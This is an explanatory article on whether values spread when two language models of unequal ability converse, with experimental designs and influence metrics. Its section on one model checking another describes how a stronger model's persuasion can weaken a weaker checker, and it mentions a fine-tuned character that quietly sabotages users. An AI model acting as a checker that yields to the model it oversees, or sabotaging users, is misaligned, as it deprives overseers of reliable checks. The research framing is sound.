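# When Two AI Models of Unequal Ability Interact, Whose Values Spread?

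## Why the stronger model might, or might not, pass on its values

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies now have these models work with each other as well as with people. Two models may draft a plan together, argue over a decision or check each other's code. They often differ in size and come from different developers, who may have trained them to favour different things. When two models disagree and then reach agreement, at least one of them has changed its position. Researchers have begun to ask which one changes, and whether that depends on which model is more able.

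Suppose a hospital's IT department runs two models. The small one was trained by its developer to put caution first, so when information is missing, it asks before acting. The other is many times larger, and its developer trained it to put speed first. The hospital's servers turn out to have a security flaw, and the two models must agree on a plan for installing the fix, even though the monitoring data is incomplete. The small model proposes trying the fix on three machines and waiting a day. The large one proposes patching everything that night, because an attacker could use the flaw at any hour. After six messages, they agree to patch everything that night. The next morning, a clerk asks the small model about a suspicious payment. It has always held payments of this kind for review, but this time it recommends releasing the money at once.

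The obvious explanation, that the stronger model prevailed because of its greater ability, may be right. But the small model might have given way to any partner that pressed it, even a smaller one, or the change might have come from something specific to these two models. It isn't even clear yet that a value passed from one model to the other.

### An answer, an opinion, a style or a value

An answer is the response to one question. If the large model mentions that forty other hospitals have installed the same fix without trouble, the small model may approve tonight's rollout while remaining just as cautious as before, because it has learned that the fast plan is less risky than it thought. An opinion is a stance on a broader matter with no settled answer, such as whether hospitals patch too slowly, but it still concerns one subject.

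Partners in a dialogue tend to converge on the same words, a habit that linguists call lexical alignment and that *What Do We See in Them?* (2021) discusses for people talking to machines. If models do the same, a small model that drops its caveats and starts writing short, firm sentences will seem to have come to value speed when only its style has changed. Experiments can easily confuse the two. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave a model a self-description that stressed either careful, uncertainty-aware reasoning or concise, decisive responses with few caveats, and set it tasks that included a security patch and a suspicious payment. The two descriptions differ in both preference (act now) and style (be brief), so a model that shifts from one to the other could be changing either.

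A value is a stable preference about what matters, and it shows across many different choices. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, separates human values from attitudes and norms because attitudes and norms usually concern specific actions or situations, while values apply across them. People also rank their values, and the ranking guides them when an action serves one value but works against another. Schwartz also ties values to feeling, but the idea of ranking can apply to a model without assuming that it feels anything. The small model's caution shows in how much speed it gives up to be careful with patches, payments and contracts.

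An experimenter must establish that a model holds a value before testing whether that value has spread. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats a choice that flips when the options are reordered, or relabeled from a and b to x and y, as a response to surface form rather than a preference. Economists also require preferences to be consistent, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of requirement to models. Because a model might be conscientious in one job and careless in another, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) ranks nine models on the same traits in five deployment contexts.

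What a model says can also differ from what it does. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures both the stance a model states and the action it picks when it has software tools to use. The paper illustrates the difference with supporting veganism and choosing a vegan restaurant. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) comes closer to measuring values in the sense used here. It scores a model on 56 values from Schwartz's survey, using ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour for each value and another model to grade the responses. This is far broader than one verdict, but it still records what a model says it would do.

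Research on people offers a test of how deep a change goes. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, distinguishes compliance, identification, and internalization. Compliance shows only while the influencer can observe it. Identification shows only while the relationship with the influencer is in mind. Internalization shows whenever the relevant values are at stake, and only it would count as the spread of a value. Kelman's early experiment told the three apart by measuring attitudes with the speaker watching, with the speaker merely in mind, and with neither. The hospital could copy this design by asking the small model about payments while the large one is still in the conversation, then with the large one gone but mentioned, and then with no mention of it.

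The copy is incomplete, though. A model may have no trace of the conversation, whereas a person can still remember it without having the speaker or the relationship in mind.

### Through the context or through the weights

A model's context is everything it reads before it responds, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The large model's messages add to the small model's context but don't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. Experiments on influence in conversation generally work this way. Liu and colleagues, for instance, place value-laden responses from other agents in a model's context without changing its weights.

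While the transcript is in its context, the small model can behave as if someone had retrained it. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a standard building block of these models on a prompt with context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with a small change to some of the weights. The stored weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the transcript is deleted. Geng and colleagues define a belief shift as the difference between a model's response to a question with the accumulated context and its response to the same question without it, so by their definition starting without that context undoes the shift.

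A conversation can still affect later decisions if something has written it down. Many agents, meaning models that act through software tools, keep notes between sessions, and *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines how these notes alter the settings an agent later chooses when it uses a tool. A single saved line, "the team prefers fast rollouts", might be enough to explain the released payment. Tallam lists several places where a change can be stored: the original training, the later training that shapes a model's conduct, a written self-description, the memory store and any further changes to the weights. Some of these are easier for people to inspect than others. Anyone can read a self-description and restore the old version. A reviewer can read the memories too, but can't tell from reading them how strongly they will influence the next decision. Changes to the weights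 can be detected only through the model's behaviour.

Training is the other route. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares the two. A model can hold a body of data in its context, or fine-tuning (further training on that data) can write it into the weights, after which the model makes its predictions with no context. In the hospital, fine-tuning might mean training the small model on a month of plans that the large model wrote. The small model can pick up the large model's priorities by learning to imitate those plans, without being persuaded. Since developers have an obvious reason to train on the abler model's outputs, the direction of influence may come entirely from their choice.

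To find out what led the small model to release the payment, the hospital would restart it without the transcript, the stored notes or any edits to its self-description, and ask again. If the model is still hasty, the haste is in its weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) examines how fast facts about users fade from each store, but not how fast values do.

### What "stronger" can mean

Calling the large model "stronger" packs at least four properties into one word.

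Capability is performance on some stated measure, and a capability gap is the difference between two models on that measure. The measure might be accuracy when each model works alone, or an Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses in head-to-head contests. Scale is the number of parameters. People use it as a rough stand-in for capability because it is easy to look up, but a recent small model can outscore an old large one.

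*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's persuasiveness as its average influence over the models that hear it, and its susceptibility as the average influence that others have over it. (The paper calls the listener the "judge", but the term has nothing to do with oversight.) It measures influence on answers, which are labels such as "sarcastic" or "literal" for short texts. Neither average is defined in terms of capability, so a model could excel at finding the flaw in a server and still write explanations that don't persuade other models.

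A model's stated confidence can also differ from its certainty. Stated confidence is how sure the model says it is. Certainty is how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly on its own, which Laustsen and colleagues measure by asking ten times. A model can write "I may be wrong about this" and give the same label all ten times, or write "definitely" and switch labels on four of them. A listener in a single exchange sees only the stated confidence.

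None of the four properties guarantees that a model has a stable value to pass on. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* argues that a model may reason well and still make incoherent economic choices. In the hospital, the large model is probably stronger on several of these properties, so we can't attribute the small model's change to any one of them.

### Three predictions about who moves

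The most natural prediction is that the stronger model will pass on its values to the weaker one. It should argue better, since it can find more considerations and answer objections before they come up. It should also be harder to persuade, since it can spot the weak step in its partner's argument. But either of these could be true without the other. A stronger model might argue better and still be easier to persuade, because it may follow a long argument more closely than a weaker model would.

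This reasoning is much more convincing for answers than for values. If the models disagree about whether the fix needs a restart, a small model that weighs evidence properly would defer to the large one, which is right more often. But it would keep its own priorities about caution and speed, because skill at patching servers is no evidence that speed matters more. The large model could still redescribe the choice so that leaving the servers unpatched overnight seems reckless, and a capable model is presumably good at that. The prediction would be doubtful if listeners changed their views no more for capable speakers than for weak ones, or if weak models shifted the views of strong ones about as often as the reverse.

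A rival view is that whether values spread depends mainly on the listener. Training that rewards a model for being agreeable could make it ready to accommodate anyone who objects. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) used computer simulations to challenge the idea that a few highly influential people drive public opinion. In its model, an idea can spread through a whole network only if enough people will adopt it after meeting a single adopter. The simulations covered crowds of people rather than two models in conversation, but they show why the listener's readiness to be persuaded may matter more than the speaker's persuasiveness.

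If weaker models also give way more easily, the two predictions agree about every pair, and the hospital can't tell from its experience which is right. A better test would pair a capable model that gives way easily with a weak one that doesn't. The hospital could also replace the large model with another small one that makes the same proposal. If the cautious model then keeps its position, the speaker mattered. More generally, a listener that shifted a lot for some speakers and hardly at all for others would be evidence against the listener-based view.

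The remaining possibility is that the outcome depends on the particular pair of models. An argument may work because it appeals to something this listener weighs heavily, or because the two models' training has left them with similar ways of explaining things. It may also push one listener further from the speaker's position without having that effect on others. Psychologists who study pairs of people isolate such effects with the social relations model. Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, splits a person's behaviour toward a partner into how the person behaves with partners in general, how people in general behave toward that partner, and the remainder, which is specific to the pair.

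In an invented example, the average shift across all pairs of models in an experiment is 40 points on a 100-point scale. The small model, as listener, shifts 10 points more than average whoever is speaking, and the large model, as speaker, produces a shift 5 points larger than average whoever is listening. The predicted shift is therefore 55 points. If the small model actually shifts 80 points on hearing the large one, the extra 25 come from either that particular pairing or chance. Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, explains that only repeated measurement can separate the two. If these unexplained differences shrank to almost nothing on repetition, the pair-based view would fail, because the listener's and speaker's averages would be enough to predict the shift in any pairing.

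Testing a single pair of models can't show whether the persuader is skilled or the listener is easily persuaded. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), which measures changes in factual answers, defines a listener's resistance as one minus the persuader's success rate. If the persuader succeeds 70% of the time, the listener's resistance is 30%, so the second figure adds no information. Separating the two effects requires testing several persuaders with several listeners.

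### When one model checks another

Now suppose the hospital has the large model write the plans and requires the small one to approve them. Developers may choose such a weak-to-strong pairing because the small model is cheaper or because they trust it more. If influence runs from the large model to the small one, the small model becomes a less effective check as they talk, and a reader of the record would see only that the two models agreed. If influence runs the other way, both the small model's caution and its mistakes restrain the large one.

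Depending on which of the three predictions is right, the hospital would want a more capable checker, a checker that is hard to sway (though it may then block good plans along with bad ones), or tests of the exact pair of models, repeated whenever either model changes. It also matters whether the influence spreads through conversation or training. A checker that starts each review with an empty context is no longer affected by the last conversation, while one whose developer retrains it on the plans it has approved carries each concession into the next review.

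## Choosing two models whose values and abilities can be told apart

An experimenter has to choose models in which size and values vary separately. When the hospital's two models agreed to patch everything that night, the larger one favoured speed and got its way. Perhaps it prevailed because it was larger, or perhaps both models already leaned towards speed and would have chosen it anyway. Repeating the conversation wouldn't show which explanation was right, because the larger model would favour speed every time.

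Two models' values and abilities are hard to tell apart because a larger model is rarely just a bigger copy of a smaller one. Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can matter more than size. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures how firmly models hold their answers to test questions by how far the chosen answer leads in the model's internal scores. The lead was 3.5 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training, and 5.0 for a post-trained one with 8 billion. A researcher who paired these two might wrongly attribute the smaller model's firmness to its size.

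In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) improved one option in a choice step by step and checked whether a model ever became less likely to pick it. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed in 58.6% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 74.3%. The researchers suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large one's outputs, may make the small model's values more coherent than the large model's.

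Values may change with size too, though the evidence is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) finds that models' preferences grow more alike as the models get larger. In *Value Portrait* (2025), larger models in a family mostly show sharper differences between the values they score high and low on. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models tend to agree more closely with human moral judgments. But *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) finds no systematic link between size and endorsement of such limitations in three model families. So two sizes of one model may not start with the same values.

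### Three ways to give two models different values

The easiest way is to take finished models from different makers and rely on their existing differences. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) did this in 480 debates using two models, Luna and Gemini, in all four ordered pairings. It measured the models' self-rated opinions. When Luna debated a copy of itself, the gap between the two sides shrank by 1.26 points on average, and for Gemini it shrank by 0.25. When the two models debated each other, the gap grew by 0.83 or 0.70 points, depending on which model had which role. The pairing clearly mattered, but Luna and Gemini differ in maker, training, ability and manner, and the design can't show which of these differences widened the gap.

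Finished models have the advantage that their values come from their whole training and so may be deeply ingrained, but the experimenter can't choose those values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. The values of the large closed models clustered in a narrow region, while those of the small open models were more spread out. A large closed model and a small open one will therefore tend to differ in values as well as size, and two large closed models may not disagree enough to be worth pairing. The choice of version also matters, because successive releases in one family had different value profiles.

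A system prompt, a standing instruction that a model reads before the conversation, costs almost nothing and can tell the model to adopt a persona, such as a cautious administrator. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) tested how much effect such prompts have. They gave each of five models five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate), making 25 combinations. All 25 answered the same questions and judged one another's anonymized answers for kindness. A formula then turned the judgments into a score for each combination, giving more weight to judges that scored higher for kindness themselves.

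The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in these scores and the underlying model for 21%. This sounds like a strong case for prompts, but the calculation is generous to the persona. It splits the variance of the score $T$ like this, where $m$ is the model:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid m)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[T \mid m])$$

The last term, the model's 21%, measures how much the five models' scores differ after each is averaged over its five personas. The other 79% is attributed to persona, but it includes any tendency of a prompt to work better on one model than on another. If the empathetic prompt changed Gemini a lot and Grok hardly at all, much of that unevenness would be counted in the 79%. That unevenness is the main concern for an experiment on influence, because the same prompt would then give the two partners values of different strength. The split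 also depends on the five personas and five models chosen, and it covers only kindness.

A prompt can also change answers before the partner has said anything. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how six models answered survey questions after a dialogue and after only the dialogue's opening instructions. The instructions alone raised the models' scores for basic beliefs about the world, and the dialogue raised them further. Without the prompt-only condition, the dialogue would have appeared to cause the whole change.

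Fine-tuning copies of one base model takes the most work, but the value remains even without a prompt. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to take on 11 characters, among them a loving one, a sarcastic one and one that quietly sabotages the user. They first wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model then answered questions in character, and the smaller models learned to prefer those answers to their own. Finally, each small model wrote about itself and talked with itself, and the team trained it on the resulting 12,000 texts.

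Maiya and colleagues told the models to stop role-playing and checked whether a classifier could still recognize the character. Fine-tuned characters held up better than prompted ones, which often fell back into the voice of a generic assistant. Chang and colleagues tested the loving character without such pressure and found little difference between the two methods. A prompted Llama scored 1579 and a fine-tuned one 1573, compared with 1426 for the original. So a prompt may be enough to make a model show a value but not keep it when a partner pushes back, although an order to drop a role is a different kind of pressure from an argument. Much of what Maiya and colleagues measured was also manner, such as whether a model was pedantic or supportive, rather than value.

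Fine-tuning a model to weaken one value can also lower its ratings of statements it wasn't trained on, with much smaller changes to its other values. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate them from 1 to 6. To weaken one value, they changed its ratings to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine, and trained the model on these ratings. On statements the models hadn't seen, ratings for the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while the other ratings moved by 0.2 to 0.6.

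Moral verdicts moved less, and unevenly. The team gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that cares less about security should be more likely to blame that person for refusing. The average gain was 5.1% for Falcon3, 10.6% for Llama 3.1 and 18.5% for Qwen3 on a score that rises as the expected verdict becomes more probable. These figures measure shifts in probability, not the share of verdicts that flipped. For conformity, survey ratings fell, but no model's verdicts moved in the expected direction.

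Part of the reason was that most of the statements about conformity described restraint, such as following rules. When the team rewrote them to describe active goals, the gain became positive in all three models. Caution, one of the hospital's two values, is also easy to write as a list of things not to do, so "Test the fix on three machines first" is probably a better training statement than "avoid acting in haste". Nie and colleagues also found that raising a value worked less well than lowering it, perhaps because most ratings were already high. To produce a model that puts speed first, lowering its ratings for caution may therefore work better than raising its ratings for speed.

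Fine-tuning can confound the comparison by reducing a model's ability. In Maiya and colleagues' study, training Llama to play a saboteur character cut its accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 67.4% to 53.9%. To guard against this, Nie and colleagues retested their models on general knowledge and arithmetic, and trained a control copy on the same survey questions without changing any ratings. Later training can also weaken a value. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) began with a Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from synthetic texts. Its score on a test of that compassion fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after further training on general helpfulness. After training on code instead, it scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from its starting score. If two models have had different training since they acquired their values, one model's value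 may already be much weaker when the conversation starts.

Fine-tuning is the best of the three methods for experiments on the spread of values, because it lets the experimenter choose the value and still find it after deleting the prompt. Prompts are good for trying out a design without training a model. Pairing finished models shows what happens when those two products interact, but reveals little about why.

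### The pull of a shared prior

Most models have learned from similar text and had similar post-training, so they share leanings (a shared prior) from before fine-tuning. Even if the fine-tuning is well chosen, both models may drift back towards this prior during a conversation. The model whose instilled value is closer to the prior will then seem to have spread its value to the other.

*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) shows that one opinion can spread even when all the agents are equally able. In each population, 100 copies of the same small model debated a statement about whether a ship stays the same ship after every part has been replaced. Half started out strongly agreeing with the statement and half strongly disagreeing. When Llama agents mostly met agents from the other side, the population moved towards agreeing with the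 statement within about 20 rounds. With the most contact between the sides, this happened even when only 10 of the 100 agents had started out agreeing. Both sides were the same model, so greater ability can't explain the minority's success. Gemma agents barely moved unless the researchers told them what their neighbours thought, so the pull differs between models. Because the study measured opinion on only one statement, it can't separate a leaning towards this view of the ship from a habit of agreeing with any statement presented.

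*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pull in conversations about values. In each ten-turn conversation, the same Gemma model played the user, and Qwen3 14B or Llama 3.1 (at 8 or 70 billion parameters) played the assistant. The conversations involved trade-offs between universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power, and between self-direction and security. The researchers compared seven conditions: one in which neither side pushed, two in which only the user pushed, two in which both pushed in the same direction, and two in which they pushed in opposite directions. To track the assistant's values, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity which values it is expressing.

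By default, all three assistants leaned towards universalism and self-direction, although the large Llama leaned only slightly towards universalism. When user and assistant pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched this leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, whichever of them was on it. This is good evidence that a prior leaning can decide which side seems to win, but weaker evidence about which model influenced the other. A side "prevailed" if the assistant's average score over the ten turns was on that side of zero, so an assistant that started on the favoured side and never moved would count as a win for that side.

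The early effects often didn't last. In one set of conversations, a prompt pushed Qwen towards self-direction while the user argued for security. Qwen's score was 2.10 after the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. In another set, the prompt and the user both pushed the 8-billion Llama towards power. Its responses favored power for three or four turns but favored universalism again by the seventh, so stopping after the second message would have given the opposite result.

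Liscio and colleagues also found that system prompts added little to the user's influence on Qwen and the smaller Llama, but did add to it for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. If larger models generally follow system prompts more faithfully, an experiment that uses prompts to instil values will make the larger model hold its value more firmly, and this will look like an effect of size. They also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly while it writes. Steering held its direction better than prompts did, but it could make the text incoherent. When they steered Qwen towards security and the user pushed the same way, a judge rated its coherence at 25 out of 100, against 88 when both pushed towards self-direction. Steering is therefore unsuitable for comparing these two values, because it damages the model's writing much more for one than for the other.

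### Swapping the values

To control for the shared prior, the experiment should be run twice. In the first run, the large model prioritizes speed and the small one prioritizes caution, and in the second they swap values. If the large model's value prevails both times, its size, or something that comes with its size, is a plausible explanation. If speed prevails both times, the shared prior is a more plausible explanation.

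Most results will fall in between, and simple arithmetic can separate the two effects. Take the large model's dominance, which is roughly how much more it moves its partner than its partner moves it. Suppose that size contributes an amount $s$ to this and that speed has a built-in advantage $v$ over caution, whoever holds it. Then

$$D_{\text{large holds speed}} = s + v, \qquad D_{\text{large holds caution}} = s - v$$

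The average of the two results is $s$, and half their difference is $v$. If the large model's dominance is 0.4 when it argues for speed and −0.2 when it argues for caution, size contributes 0.1 and the value contributes 0.3. The hospital, which has seen only the first arrangement, would attribute the whole 0.4 to size.

The arithmetic depends on both values taking hold equally well in both models. If training for caution works on the small model but barely on the large one, the large model will give way easily in the second arrangement because it barely held the value to begin with, and $s$ will come out too low. Each model therefore needs testing on its own before any conversation, on choices unlike those in its training. Asking a model about its values is a poor test. When Chang and colleagues asked eight models to rate their own kindness, Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating,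 although it ranked third in the models' judgments of one another, and Grok 4 gave itself full marks but ranked sixth.

### How large is the gap?

Differences in parameter count are most informative within one model family, where the models share a maker and have similar data and post-training. Even there, parameter count is only a rough guide to ability. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, but Chang and colleagues list scores of 41.7% and 50.5%, respectively, on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Models of different sizes may also differ in how open they are to influence. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that the internal representations of Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter model change little over a conversation, while those of larger Gemma models change more.

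Accuracy when each model works alone is closer to what people usually mean by ability. Researchers need to measure it on tasks like those in the conversation, since a model can be good at science questions and poor at judging the risk of a software fix. They also need to measure it after fine-tuning, which may have changed it.

An Elo rating puts models from different families on one scale. In the usual version, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in a head-to-head contest. But the rating depends on the other contestants. When Chang and colleagues added two models to a pool of four, Grok 4's rating for kindness fell from 1501 to 1478 without any change to Grok 4. The rating also depends on what the judges reward. On the public leaderboard LMArena, people choose which of two responses they prefer, so a model can gain points by being charming, and charm is hard to separate from persuasiveness.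 An experiment that used those ratings to measure ability could therefore mistake the effect of persuasiveness for the effect of ability.

Votes on correctness are safer. Chang and colleagues had 15 models choose between one another's answers to the GPQA questions without an answer key, and the votes put only 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. For most experiments, though, it is simpler to choose two models from the same family by parameter count and report the gap in their accuracy.

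### One full design

The following hypothetical design uses Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The experimenter fine-tunes two copies of each size, one to put caution first and one to put speed first, which makes six models. The experimenter also trains a third copy of each size on the same questions, with the ratings unchanged. These three copies are left out of the conversations and are used only to measure the effect of the training itself.

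Each of the three cautious models is then paired with each of the three fast ones. Each of the nine pairings runs twice, once with each model speaking first. Each model also talks with a copy of itself, as a self-play baseline. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses such baselines for traits like flattery, comparing how much a model flatters a given partner with how much it flatters its own copy.

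| Conversations | Cells | What they isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite values, different sizes (3 pairs of sizes × 2 ways to assign the values × 2 speaking orders) | 12 | The effect of the size gap, averaged over the value swap |
| Opposite values, same size (3 sizes × 2 speaking orders) | 6 | The advantage of one value when neither side is larger |
| Each model with its own copy (3 sizes × 2 values) | 6 | Drift that happens without an opposing partner |
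| Total | 24 | |

With 40 dilemmas and five repetitions of each, each cell has 200 conversations and the whole experiment has 4,800. Before and after each conversation, both models would make choices in areas the conversation didn't cover, such as payments and contracts. If the models discuss patches and the small model's choices change only for patches, no value has spread.

The same cells can also separate the effect of the speaker's size from the effect of the listener's. One comparison measures how far the cautious 4-billion model moves when it meets the fast model at each of the three sizes. The listener and both values stay the same, so any difference comes from the speaker. A second comparison keeps the fast 27-billion model as the speaker and varies the size of the cautious listener, which shows whether larger models are harder to move. If larger models are both more persuasive and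 easier to persuade, the two effects could cancel out in the overall result, and only these comparisons would reveal them.

Adding pairs that differ in size but share a value would take another 12 cells and bring the total to 7,200 conversations. These cells would show how a larger partner affects the small model when the two have nothing to disagree about. If the small model still starts to write like the large one, some of the shift in the other cells is probably a change in style rather than values.

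The 200 conversations in a cell all involve the same two models, so a precise result for that pair could still be misleading about the effect of size. Fine-tuning depends partly on chance, and one copy of a model may hold its value more firmly than another copy would. Training each of the six models three times, and running the 24 cells once for each set, would take 14,400 conversations and show how much the result varies between sets. All the models would still come from one family, so someone would have to repeat the experiment with another maker's models to find out whether the result reflects size in general or the way Google makes its small models.

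## Measuring who moved whom

Most studies of persuasion measure only the listener, but when two models talk, the persuader may change more than its target. In *To Manipulate or Not*, pairs of models debated the cause of climate change, and only one model in each pair received a stance to argue. Both rated their opinion from 0 to 6, with 6 meaning that human activity is the main cause. When both were copies of Luna, the model without a stance moved down by 0.11 points on average, while the one with a stance moved up by 1.23. A researcher who measured only the target would have concluded that the debates had almost no effect.

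### Signed change, the gap and the baseline

A model's signed change is its score after the conversation minus its score before. Suppose the hospital scores each model by the percentage of test choices in which it takes the cautious option. If the small model falls from 80 to 50 and the large one rises from 20 to 30, their signed changes are −30 and +10, so the small model moved three times as far.

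Averaging signed changes can hide movement. If the two models swap values for half of the conversations, the large model's score may rise by 10 points in one half and fall by 10 in the other. Its average change is then zero, although it moved towards its partner every time. Counting movement towards the partner as positive, whether the score rises or falls, is safer.

The change in the gap between the models shows how much they converged, but not which one moved. In the example the gap shrinks from 60 points to 20, and it would have shrunk just as much if the small model had moved 40 points and the large one none. If the two had nearly traded places, with the small model falling to 30 and the large one rising to 70, the gap would be 40 points, and two large changes would look like a modest convergence. Averaging over different pairs also hides changes in the gap itself. Across all 480 debates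 in *To Manipulate or Not*, the mean change was 0.01 points, because copies of the same model converged while different models diverged.

Some of this movement might have happened with any partner. Suppose that when each model talks with a copy of itself, the small one still falls from 80 to 60 and the large one stays at 20. Then only 10 of the small model's 30 points are due to the large model, and the two influenced each other equally. This self-play baseline removes drift from long conversation, but a copy with the same value never contradicts the model. Pairing the model with an opponent of the same size and the opposite value shows the effect of contradiction without a difference in size.

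Groups need a different baseline because their members may all drift the same way at once. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) placed 48 agents in a network and had them judge medical statements over ten rounds. They measured an agent's influence by how much more its neighbours followed its changes of belief than randomly chosen agents did. When they mixed in models fine-tuned for fields such as medicine or chemistry, some agents had consistently more influence than others. Every model had 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

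### Partnerward pull and dominance

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, by Ko and Geiping (June 2026), turns these ideas into measures for pairs of models. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including school uniforms, the death penalty and the four-day week. They told one model that it believed the case for the proposal and the other that it believed the case against. They paired six models in every combination and a seventh, GPT-4.1 nano, only with GPT-4o mini. Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5 also debated with their roles swapped, which made 17 pairings. Each model also debated a copy of itself under the same two roles.

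To compare responses, Ko and Geiping used an embedding, which converts a text into a list of numbers (384 here) so that similar texts lie close together. They subtracted each topic's average so that responses wouldn't differ merely because their subjects did. A model's endpoint is the position of its final response. Write $e_A$ for model A's endpoint after debating itself and $e_{A|B}$ for its endpoint after debating B. A's partnerward pull is

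$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(e_{A|B} - e_A)\cdot(e_B - e_A)}{\lVert e_B - e_A\rVert^2}$$

This is the share of the straight line from A's self-play endpoint to B's that A travels when it meets B. A pull of 0 means no movement along the line, and a pull of 1 means that A got as far as B's usual endpoint. A negative pull means that A moved away. Dominance compares the two pulls:

$$D_{A\text{ over }B} = \alpha_{B|A} - \alpha_{A|B}$$

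Pair contraction measures how much closer together the models end than their self-play endpoints were:

$$C_{AB} = 1 - \frac{\lVert e_{A|B} - e_{B|A}\rVert}{\lVert e_A - e_B\rVert}$$

Off-axis drift is the distance a model ends up to the side of the line, divided by the line's length.

An invented example with two numbers instead of 384 shows how these measures relate. In self-play, the large model ends at (0, 0) and the small one at (10, 0). After they talk, the large model ends at (2, 3) and the small one at (4, 3). The large model has moved 2 of the 10 units towards its partner, a pull of 0.2, and the small one has moved 6, a pull of 0.6, so the large model's dominance is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. They end 2 units apart instead of 10, so contraction is 80%, and each has an off-axis drift of 0.3. One model can also dominate another without the two becoming very similar. If the small model had ended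 at (4, −3), dominance would still be 0.4, but the models would be 6.3 units apart and contraction would be only 37%.

In the real debates, mean contraction was 23.6%. It ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart than their self-play endpoints. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665. Nano's average comes from one partner, so it may reflect that pairing more than how easily nano is influenced in general. Haiku's average comes from five partners. Haiku dominated all five, though its lead over Qwen 3.5 was too small to distinguish from zero. Off-axis drift averaged 0.817, but most of that was ordinary variation. Drift was still 0.752 when Ko and Geiping replaced a model's endpoint with its self-play endpoint from a different topic.

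Ko and Geiping didn't measure the models' ability, so the study doesn't test whether ability predicts dominance. Still, in at least three pairs the dominant model is the one that would generally rank lower on published benchmarks.

| Dominant model | Partner | Dominance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Gemini Flash | 0.245 | 0.064 to 0.431 |
| GPT-4o mini | Nemotron | 0.251 | 0.115 to 0.382 |
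| Gemini Flash | Grok 4.1 | 0.332 | 0.215 to 0.437 |

These three intervals come from resampling the 20 topics, and all exclude zero. They are good evidence that the more capable model doesn't always dominate, at least on this measure. They don't show whether ability helps on average, because the models also differ in developer and training.

The order of averaging greatly affects the results. Ko and Geiping calculated each measure for each topic and then averaged the results. When they averaged the endpoints over topics first, mean contraction rose to 44.0% and dominance changed sign in 7 of the 17 pairings. They prefer the topic-by-topic version because averaging the endpoints first cancels out real differences between topics. Still, results that can reverse with the averaging method should be treated with caution, and experimenters should choose the method before seeing the data.

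Chance variation can also create pull where there is no influence. Suppose the large model usually ends near (0, 0), but its self-play debate happened to end at (0, 5). It then debates the small model, ignores it and ends at its usual (0, 0). The formula gives it a pull of 0.2, because returning from (0, 5) to (0, 0) brings it a little closer to (10, 0). If the self-play debate had ended at (0, −5) instead, the pull would again be 0.2, so the error doesn't average out. The error is larger for models whose responses vary more from run to run, and those models will look more dominated than they are. Treating a second self-play run as if it were a debate with the partner would show how much pull arises by chance.

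Some of the movement in these debates was in manner. Claude Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. In a debate about phones in schools, it asked whether the two models had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it, and Gemini took up the theme. The models also reported their stance on a questionnaire after every turn, and their stances didn't always move with the embeddings. Grok's responses came to resemble its partners', but its stance remained different from theirs. So these dominance scores describe how models talk and frame an issue and aren't evidence that a value spread.

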